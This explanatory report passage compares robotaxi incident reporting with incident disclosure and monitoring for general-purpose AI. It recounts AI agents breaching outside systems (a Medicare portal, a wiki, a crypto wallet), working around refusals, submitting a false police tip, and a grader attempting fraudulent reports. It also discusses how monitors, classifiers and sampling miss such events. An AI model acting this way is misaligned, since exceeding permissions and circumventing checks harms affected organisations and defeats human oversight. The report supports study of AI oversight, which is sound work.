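Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. This may well be true, and it is compatible with NHTSA's statement if the later incidents mostly happened in the winter. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it, so there could have been violations since March that weren't cited.

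Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents there were. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an article on an AI news site, reports that NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin, but that NHTSA keeps the total and the manufacturer's count confidential. The manufacturer's count was zero in October 2025, and the fact that NHTSA now withholds it suggests that Waymo has since supplied incidents from its own records.

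### No collision, no report

Crash reports under the SGO could not have revealed any of this, because Waymo's cars hit nobody. California's hard-braking reports did not apply in Georgia or Texas, and they would have missed a car that rolls past a bus without braking hard. Mileage studies count crashes, so Waymo could have a far lower injury rate than human drivers and still break this law every week.

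The crash-reporting system did work in another case that winter. On 23 January 2026, the day the NTSB opened its school bus investigation, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed its SGO report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). By contrast, the agency had learned of about two dozen school bus passes in Austin from a school district's lawyers and the press.

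In its recall report, Waymo argued that its cars' sensors were still fully able to detect and avoid people when the cars passed a bus. That is a fair point about how much danger the fault caused, and no child was hit. But the sensors were also working in the Santa Monica crash. A child who runs out from behind a large vehicle can leave a car too little time to stop, which is why traffic has to wait.

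Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers are, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Human drivers set a low standard, with a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in the Austin district, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. At 1.5 a week, Waymo's cars would add about 54 in a 36-week school year, less than 1% of the total.

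Whether that is a good record depends on how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered, rather than how many miles they drove. If they encountered 2,000 in the period of the 19 violations, they would have passed about one in 105, compared with one in 1,050 if they encountered 20,000. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for every vehicle, but no public source gives it.

Citations also affect a fleet differently from human drivers. The district's cameras had helped to reduce violations from a previous level of 10,000 to 12,000 a year, and its transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, noted that there were fewer repeat offenders. A person can learn from a ticket, but Waymo's cars share their software, so all 19 tickets were in effect for the same driver, and its behavior would not change until engineers changed the program.

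### San Francisco's dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025, a large power cut knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. The California DMV learned about it from residents' social media posts and the news. The state's disengagement reports could not have shown the stoppages because they exempted cars in commercial service, and the SGO does not cover a stationary car that nobody hits.

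Waymo must have known where its own cars were, but it had no duty to report the stops. According to the California State Assembly, the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot, and a later software update helps them interpret signals that have lost power.

California's new immobilization reports would capture only part of such an event, because they leave out cars that block a junction for several minutes and then continue on their own. According to the State Assembly, many of the December stops may have ended that way. A reporting rule based on how long a car is stopped in a lane would cover those stops.

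The city had given a warning of this kind almost three years earlier, in January 2023, when the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the state to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially citywide. It cited emergency calls about automated vehicles that had blocked traffic for anything from a few minutes to hours. The reports were concentrated on downtown streets, bus and cycle routes, and the streets with the most serious crashes.

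The authority thought the calls represented only a fraction of the stops. Most of the reported stops happened late at night, when few people were about, and many witnesses wouldn't think to call 911 about a stationary car. Outsiders supplied the only public evidence, but their reports also reflect where people were awake and willing to call.

### Interference with first responders

Firefighters and police faced a more dangerous version of the same problem when driverless cars blocked their way or drove into emergency scenes. San Francisco's public safety officials warned about this, and California passed a law in response in 2024. It requires companies to keep a telephone line for emergency services, and it lets responders move a driverless car themselves and send an electronic message telling a company to keep its cars out of an area.

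NHTSA took up the matter nationally in July 2026, when its head, Jonathan Morrison, called on companies to fix the faults that led their cars to interfere with first responders. He planned to meet developers about it in the following weeks. He told Bloomberg that emergency crews don't bring extra people to drive cars away, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

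The federal crash data were again of little use. A fire engine that loses two minutes behind a robotaxi has not crashed, and any harm would be to someone at another address. No driving log could record that harm, so an analyst would have to match the car's position with the fire department's dispatch times to find it. California's immobilization reports would show such a delay only if the car then needed a human to move it.

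Morrison also announced plans for federal rules on how automated vehicles must behave. NHTSA will first ask the public and industry which "behavioral competencies" the rules should cover, then set tests to measure them. He hopes to finish before the end of President Trump's term. The rules would give regulators limits like those in an aircraft's flight manual, but would cover only the situations their writers anticipate.

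### Tesla robotaxis in school zones

In the most recent case, NHTSA received a petition from a member of the public on 23 September 2026 alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the reduced speed limits that apply at certain times in school zones. The petitioner sent links to three videos. On 9 October, NHTSA opened a file covering an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles to decide whether to grant the petition.

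NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes the evidence as social media reports. It lists no crashes, injuries or manufacturer reports. Three videos are weak evidence, because they may show one fault, three unrelated mistakes or, if the zone's lower limit was not in force at the time, no violation. The file also does not show whether Tesla's own checks had found any speeding.

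Speeding in school zones should be the easiest of the failures described here to detect from telemetry, since the limit is a number. But the car's speed has to be checked against a separate list of school zones and their hours, because the software may fail to recognise that a zone is active. It may then log the limit as 35 miles per hour when the real one is 20, and a car travelling at 34 will appear to be obeying the law.

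### Events nobody had defined

A monitor finds only the events that someone has defined, but the rule for each of these failures would have been short. The example rules below, including their numbers, are invented for illustration.

| Failure | A rule that would count it | Outside information to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a stopped school bus | Car moves past a school bus whose stop arm is out | Video from the bus |
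| Stopping at dark signals | Car stands in a traffic lane for more than two minutes with no queue ahead | The power company's record of the outage |
| Interfering with first responders | Car stays in the path of an emergency vehicle with its lights on for more than 10 seconds | Dispatch times and crews' reports |
| Speeding in a school zone | Car exceeds the zone's limit by 5 mph for 3 seconds during its active hours | The school district's calendar and the city's list of zones |

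Such rules are easy to write afterwards. An airline can keep much the same list of events because every flight goes through the same few phases. No list drawn up in advance will be complete for city driving, because it involves far more situations and a software update can create a fault in one that the cars used to handle well, as happened with the buses.

Stored recordings partly make up for this, because a company can search them again once it knows what to look for. NHTSA relied on this in its 3 December letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked for every incident in the previous three years in which a car was alleged to have passed a bus that was loading, unloading or had its stop arm out. For incidents the SGO did not cover, it wanted video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after. It also asked how Waymo first learned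 of each incident and, if the company found it itself, through which internal process.

After a single news report, a search like this can show how many times the same failure happened, which software versions were involved and how often it happened per encounter. A crash reporting form could not show this, because its fields are fixed when the report is filed. But the search works only if the company still has the recordings and the cars' sensors captured the relevant details. If the lights and sign on the Atlanta bus really were hidden from the car, a search for cars that passed visible stop signals could miss the start of that manoeuvre.

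Someone also has to ask for the recordings. NHTSA sent its letter more than ten weeks after the Atlanta incident, when Waymo had already finished installing its first fix. The agency could demand the recordings because a witness had filmed a bus in Atlanta and a school district had cameras on its own buses. If a failure happens on a street with no cameras and few witnesses, the company's engineers may be the only people able to notice it, and they generally have no duty to report it unless there is a crash.

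## Incident reports and usage monitoring for general-purpose AI today

Some developers of general-purpose AI must report serious incidents by law, but in 2026 the public learned about misbehaving AI agents mostly from developers' voluntary disclosures, outside researchers and the Australian government. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser.

### Reporting laws

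The main legal duties are in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, which are in force, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish reports |
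| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | Reports are exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summaries start in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The office issues annual reports |

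The EU duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. It covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. An incident is serious if AI directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

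Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadline. The deadlines come from the code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to help show that they comply. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

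SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

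Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Under each law, the deadline starts when the developer learns of the incident, much as the SGO's five days start from notice. A developer that takes three months to discover an incident can therefore still report it on time.

Few of the cases described below would clearly meet these definitions. An agent that breaks into a government statistics website without hurting anyone probably hasn't caused a critical safety incident under California's definition. The EU code comes closer because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act is aimed at models on the European market, so it may not cover one of the best-known incidents of 2026, which involved an internal OpenAI agent and a website in Australia.

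The main federal measure of late 2026 is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a pledge in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Outside evaluators could improve how companies look for incidents, but the pledge does not legally require companies to report them.

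### OpenAI's 19 published cases

OpenAI began publishing cases regularly after two embarrassing episodes. In July 2026, its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In early September, outside researchers revealed what OpenAI calls the "wiki incident". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a team led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

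A day after their report came out, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that developers neither authorised nor wanted. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the company published six cases within two weeks. As with the robotaxis and school buses, outsiders with access to an independent record brought the problem to public attention.

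By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases, the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) found that most had occurred in May or June but that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. The four cases added that week were all from June, and OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September.

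OpenAI rated two of those four "critical". In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site had refused its request. In the other, a model looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. In a third case, on 26 June, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September and published the case in mid-October.

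In at least two of these cases, the models' written reasoning contained warning signs. The reasoning of the model that took the hospital data included repeated questions about whether its actions were ethical, and the reasoning of the one that used the wallet included questions about whether it had permission. OpenAI's logs therefore already contained the evidence, much as Austin's bus cameras had recorded robotaxis before anyone looked for them.

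In the hospital case, OpenAI used another model to grade the research task, and it also failed to consistently flag the unauthorised access. In the 6 October case, a different grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. Models that check other models can review far more activity than people could read, but they can also be wrong or misbehave.

That October case appeared on the page within ten days, much faster than the cases from the summer. By then, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all evaluation traffic and all reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The wider monitoring may explain the improvement, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

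### The Australian Medicare portal

The Medicare breach has the best public record of any of these incidents because a senator's request led the Australian government to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from them.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

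OpenAI found the breach while reviewing records of "billions" of past evaluation and training runs, and its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company notified Services Australia on 10 September by writing to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records or personal information, deleted anything, or kept access to the server.

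Services Australia saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, but its part was short compared with the 83 days between the breach and the email.

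Australia's government then disclosed the breach. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the announcement on 24 September, along with Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's criticism of OpenAI's response. The government set up a taskforce and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

The portal's owner could check part of OpenAI's account by testing the vulnerability independently. California's DMV was in a weaker position with Cruise because the crucial evidence was the company's own video. But a server's owner may not be able to tell what an agent was trying to do or whether it tried the same thing elsewhere, so the developer's records are still necessary.

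### Anthropic's reports and the false police tip

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Anthropic then searched its own evaluations and announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. A configuration error in an outside partner's environment had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic traced the problem by reviewing old transcripts, which record what a model received, wrote and did.

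Anthropic later argued that the models' actions were misaligned but narrow in scope, noting that they kept trying to solve the assigned exercises, never hid evidence and sometimes tried to stop. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, which weakens the explanation that the model acted only because it thought it was in a simulation.

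Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less severe cases. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained restricted data, and worked around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified those agencies and briefed the White House. It described the effects as minimal in the cases it had identified so far. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

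One case was a false tip about an unsolved murder. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators.

The instructions for the exercise told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the cases in the report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The police form fits that description less well, since Claude did not have to work around a ban on submitting forms.

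Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department then found the submission in the website's records and called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days, most of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

| Stage | Medicare portal | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| From the incident to its discovery | At most 54 days | 72 days |
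| From discovery to telling the organisation affected | At least 29 days | 9 days |
| From telling the organisation to the news becoming public | At most 14 days | 2 days |
| Total | At most 97 days | 83 days |

A strict reporting deadline could have shortened the second stage, especially for OpenAI, but the companies would have had to review their logs sooner to shorten the first.

### How developers monitor models

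Developers use software to review AI activity as it happens and afterwards. A common tool is a classifier, which is a program (often itself an AI model) that reads text or actions and sorts them into categories such as "allowed" and "prohibited".

Real-time classifiers can stop an action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that classifiers on the company's generally released models check inputs and outputs and block prohibited cyber activity. After the July incidents, Anthropic added a classifier to its internal cyber evaluations to look for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

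Anthropic built a modified version for reinforcement learning, because a model under training could learn to evade a monitor that affects its rewards. The company has deployed this version in higher-risk training environments. Some of those environments were still paused in late August while staff reviewed them or waited for an updated classifier.

Offline monitoring examines transcripts after the work is finished. It can't prevent the first harmful action, but it can reveal patterns across many runs, and it lets a company search old records for a newly discovered problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of models, with sections on evaluating the offline monitors and on their limitations.

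Developers also look for problems in ordinary conversations. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI judges to review millions of conversations in several languages. The judges explain what went wrong, quote the evidence and assess how the problem affected the user. The review focuses particularly on conversations in which the user's mood worsens, which are about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

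User unhappiness helps investigators find violations, but they would miss most violations if they relied on it alone. Suppose users become unhappy in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those conversations contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, 100 of the unhappy ones and 950 of the others would contain a violation. Reviewing only the unhappy conversations would find violations at about twice the rate of reviewing conversations at random, but would miss about 90% of them.

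Other tools summarise usage instead of judging each conversation. Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, uses a model to extract the main features of each conversation, groups similar conversations, and then uses a model to describe each group. It leaves out private details and very small groups, so analysts can see what people commonly do with Claude without reading individual chats. This can reveal a new kind of use that nobody had thought to search for, but a single false police tip would probably not appear in the summary.

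### How much activity the monitors cover

Anthropic and OpenAI have both widened their monitoring since the summer, but they describe its coverage in different ways.

| Activity | Coverage described by the developer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and evaluations | All traffic, after an expansion announced by October 2026 |
| Anthropic's evaluations before the July incidents | Real-time monitoring of some high-risk tests; generally an automated review of only a sample of transcripts afterwards |
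| Anthropic's internal use of frontier agents | Offline monitoring of coding agents, extended by the end of August to most other forms of use |

Anthropic says the gap in its earlier monitoring was evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. This mattered because cyber evaluations run many thousands of times, reward persistence, and use models with reduced safeguards.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in 2 of 200,000 runs, and a company reviews a random 5% of the transcripts. The chance of seeing at least one of the two dangerous runs is:

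1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

A company that monitors a 5% sample of its AI's runs can adequately measure something that happens in one run out of a hundred. But if only two runs were dangerous, it would miss both about nine times out of ten, even if its monitor recognised dangerous behaviour perfectly.

Reviewing every transcript is not enough if the monitor is inaccurate or people disregard its warnings. Anthropic had this problem with its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. During a freeze on changes that began in April and lasted about a month, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as rewarding cheating or containing broken tasks. It reinstated them only after engineers fixed them.

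### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report that includes the appendix on the company's own monitoring (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

In that part of the report, Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that existing measures would probably mitigate any catastrophic harm from it. The company thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that remains unknown. If a model did, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that the company could mitigate catastrophic harm. Monitoring matters to both judgements about mitigation, because a company can't respond to behaviour it hasn't noticed.

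METR's review was relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not search transcripts or test the monitors themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part of the review, but METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

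METR should have better access in its later work. On 15 October, five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The reviewers, who had started under the earlier terms, did not have this access. SecureBio and Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators.

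### Which disclosures include a denominator

A count of incidents, like a count of crashes, is hard to interpret without a measure of exposure. OpenAI's 19 cases can't simply be divided by the "billions" of runs in its retrospective review to get a rate, because at least the October case happened after that review had found the Medicare breach. The published cases may also be only some of those OpenAI found.

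Anthropic has given figures that allow at least a rough rate for some kinds of behaviour.

| Disclosure | Events found | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July review of evaluations | 3 incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems | More than 141,000 runs |
| Anthropic's wider scan | 4 incidents in which models reached the open internet | 481 million transcripts |
| Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview | Restriction circumvention in less than 0.01% of completions | Completions, with the rate given instead of a count |

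The July figures, from Chan's (2026) *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, work out at about one incident per 47,000 runs. The wider scan, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, gives about one per 120 million transcripts, a rate some 2,500 times lower. The July review concentrated on cybersecurity tests, in which a model is told to attack something, while the much larger set of transcripts will include many tasks in which a model had little reason or opportunity to break into anything. The lower rate therefore does not mean that the models became safer.

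How a company counts incidents also matters. In the wider scan, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four separate runs. Attacks by two other models bring the number of runs to at least six, although the total is four incidents. Either number could be useful, but the number of runs better matches a denominator of individual transcripts.

The figures for Claude Mythos Preview use a different unit, the share of completions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings about the model, lists a rate below 0.01% (fewer than one in 10,000) for attempts to get around restrictions. The rates for clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data transfers were each below 0.0002% (fewer than one in 500,000).

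A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in a single task. If a task takes 200 completions and each has an independent 0.01% chance of containing an attempt to get around a restriction, the chance of at least one attempt during the task is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

Anthropic's figure is an upper limit, and such attempts probably cluster in difficult tasks, so the real share of affected tasks could be well below 2%. The rates also include only behaviour that the monitor detected. If it detected half of the attempts, the true rate would be twice the measured one.

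## Which parts of the vehicle model carry over to general-purpose AI

Vehicle monitoring relies on seven features of driving and how governments regulate it. General-purpose AI shares some of these features, depending on the product. A robotaxi has much more in common with an agent that uses a fixed set of tools than with a chat assistant that will discuss almost anything.

### Seven parts compared

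| Part of the vehicle model | Agent with a fixed set of tools | Open-ended chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stated domain | Could have one: a list of allowed files, sites and tools | Lacks one, beyond a list of banned uses |
| Harm that a sensor can detect | Has this in part: deleted data, payments, failed services | Mostly lacks it: the harm happens to the reader |
| Physical threshold | Lacks one, but could have digital limits | Lacks one |
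| Unit of exposure | Has several: tool calls, tasks, sessions | Has conversations, but seldom a count of the risky ones |
| Operator who sees the whole fleet | Has this in part: the operator sees actions, but not all their effects | Has this in part: the operator sees the text, but not what users do next |
| Reporting clock that starts on notice | Has one for severe incidents at the largest developers | The same |
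| Regulator able to order a recall | Has one in the EU; the US has none for models as such | The same |

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed giving AI an operational design domain (ODD) like a car's. Khlaaf argued that the risks of general models were intractable to assess because nobody had defined where the models were meant to work. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf would assess each use of a model separately, describing its application, the people involved, the interfaces, the protected groups it could affect and the assets at stake.

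These categories help assessors think of hazards, but most are too vague for software to enforce. A chat assistant can't tell whether a question about a tired child falls under "human health" as easily as a car can compare its speed with a limit of 45 miles per hour. An agent's domain is easier to enforce because the deployer (the company that puts the model to use) can list the permitted files and tools and block everything else.

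An air bag deployment is a clear sign of a crash that doesn't depend on anyone judging how serious the crash was. Some harm by AI agents leaves an equally clear trace. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers record agents' work, describes logs of individual model calls and tool uses, with timestamps, delays and costs. These logs are a fair counterpart to the parameters on a flight recorder. But a log entry for a deleted file doesn't show whether the user wanted it deleted.

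Thresholds are harder to carry over. Braking at 5 m/s² has much the same effect on passengers in any car, but no physical constant determines how many repeated steps are too many for an agent. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a monitor that raises an alarm if an agent keeps circling through the same states or stays in one state for five steps. The alarms were correct 86% of the time on runs by the coding agent SWE-agent, but only 16% of the time on another set of coding runs, SWE-smith.

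Even the 86% is less useful than it looks, because the study also gives a "lift" of 1.02. That normally means an alarm was 1.02 times as likely to be correct as one raised on a random run, so about 84% of the SWE-agent runs must have failed anyway. The best lift, 1.27, came from simulated airline customer service. An agent's operator has no flight manual to start from and has to find limits that work for each product.

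Exposure is easy to measure when one company runs the whole product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in sessions and turns. A turn is the time Claude works before it stops. A later Anthropic study analysed about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people.

Many other companies build their own products on Claude, and Anthropic cannot reliably link their separate requests into sessions. It estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls took irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, but without sessions it could not estimate how many tasks included one. If tasks averaged 50 calls, the irreversible calls could be spread across 40% of tasks or concentrated in fewer than 1%.

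A robotaxi company can see the car, the street and the collision. With general-purpose AI, the developer sees requests to the model and the deployer sees its own application, but often neither sees what happens next. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of government, academic and industry experts for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some participants couldn't see what outside applications did with their data, or which AI tools staff used on personal accounts.

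*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that the downstream effects of agents could be invisible even to companies that monitor the agents. For example, if an agent sends a supplier the wrong order, the supplier may be the only one to notice. In this respect, much general-purpose AI resembles private cars with Level 2 driver assistance more than a robotaxi fleet. If people download a model and run it themselves, its developer may see nothing.

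Lawmakers have already copied the reporting deadline for severe incidents. They could also copy the SGO's broad definition of notice, which includes unverified reports. The wording of such rules matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how carmakers gave misleading answers and denied that faults concerned safety when NHTSA's requirements on defect documents were unclear. One of them later issued a recall for the faults NHTSA had identified.

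Wei and Heim give a similar example from US data breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a developer that refuses. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that US agencies such as NHTSA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already use their recall and enforcement powers against unsafe products that contain AI. Those powers cover cars and medical devices, but not language models as such. A developer could quickly recall a model on its own servers, but nobody can retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

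### The evaluation contract

Once a company publishes counts of incidents or interventions, other people will use them to rank products. Lin and colleagues argued in September 2026 that this is a recurring error in judging deployed AI, in which people treat data that companies collected for monitoring or legal compliance as if they were designed for comparison. Even accurate data may not support such a ranking.

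Lin and colleagues describe four mismatches between data and claim, in construct (the quality to be measured), exposure, domain and capture. As a remedy, they propose an "evaluation contract" that states the assumptions that must hold before the data count as evidence. To write it, they start from the claim and work back to the data it needs. The contract also includes a governance requirement, which covers who controls the data and who chose the comparison.

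Anthropic's figures on Claude Code provide a good test because they include interruptions, which closely resemble disengagements. New users interrupt Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A critic might conclude from this that Claude Code becomes less reliable the more someone uses it.

| Part of the contract | What it requires | Problem with the critic's claim |
|---|---|---|
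| Construct | Show that the measure represents the quality in question | Many interruptions aren't failures: in 7% of them, the user already had enough help to continue alone |
| Exposure | State the opportunity for an event | A turn may last 45 seconds or 45 minutes, and a long one offers more chances to interrupt |
| Domain | State the users and conditions the claim covers | Experienced users may give Claude harder tasks |
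| Capture | Document how events enter the data | New users more often approve each action in advance, so they have less need to interrupt |
| Governance | State who holds the data and how outsiders can check them | Anthropic holds the data, Claude classified the reasons for interruptions, and privacy rules prevent manual inspection |

The claim fails on every point. Anthropic interprets the increase as a change in how people supervise Claude, because experienced users also let it act without approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. That interpretation is plausible, but it needs the same scrutiny. The company also reports that interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have learned to write better instructions in those months, so the drop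 in interventions can't be attributed to the model alone.

A claim that met the contract would be much narrower. For example, it could be that version B of an agent tries to leave its permitted folders less often per 1,000 tasks than version A, with the same mix of tasks and approval settings, according to logs an outside auditor can check.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their contract is conceptual and that they haven't shown how far it transfers beyond driving. The contract also doesn't specify how close a match must be. It is mainly useful for preventing bad comparisons, and a regulator often doesn't need a comparison, as in the Avride case.

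### A coding agent with a stated domain

A coding agent is probably the best candidate for something like flight data monitoring. In a hypothetical example, a retailer lets an agent work on two code repositories, one for its website and one for its payment software. The agent may read and edit files, run tests, download approved packages and propose changes for a human to accept. It has no access to customer data or the live website.

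The retailer enforces these limits with a sandbox, a closed environment that blocks everything else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approach safe but demanding to maintain, because someone must configure each new capability. Asking a person to approve every action instead leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

The retailer then defines four exceedances, each with two levels, as an airline would.

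| Exceedance | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the domain | One blocked attempt to reach a file, site or tool that isn't on the list | An attempt that succeeds |
| Retrying a refused action | Three attempts on the same target in one task | Ten attempts, or one that gets around the refusal |
| Mass deletion | More than 20 existing files in one task | More than 200, or any backup |
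| Weakening the tests | Deleting or disabling one existing test | Five tests, or any test of the payment code |

The sandbox and the code server count the events, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. The denominator is the number of tasks. For deletions and tests, it includes only tasks in which the agent could edit files, since neither can happen in a task that only involves reading code.

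Within a working day of each second-level event, an engineer reads the full log and asks the person who set the task what they wanted. The team tracks first-level events as weekly rates by repository, type of task and agent version. Each week someone also reads 50 random tasks with no exceedance, to look for kinds of failure that nobody has defined yet.

Suppose the agent normally makes 3 blocked attempts to leave its domain per 1,000 tasks. In the week after an update, it makes 30 in 5,000 tasks. The team would expect about 15, give or take 4, so the increase is probably real. An engineer finds that 18 of the attempts involved a folder of shared code that a colleague had moved out of the repository without updating the list. The other 12 are 2.4 per 1,000 tasks, close to the usual rate. The outdated list caused the increase, rather than the update, much as flight data can show a deviation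 when a crew has simply sidestepped to a parallel runway.

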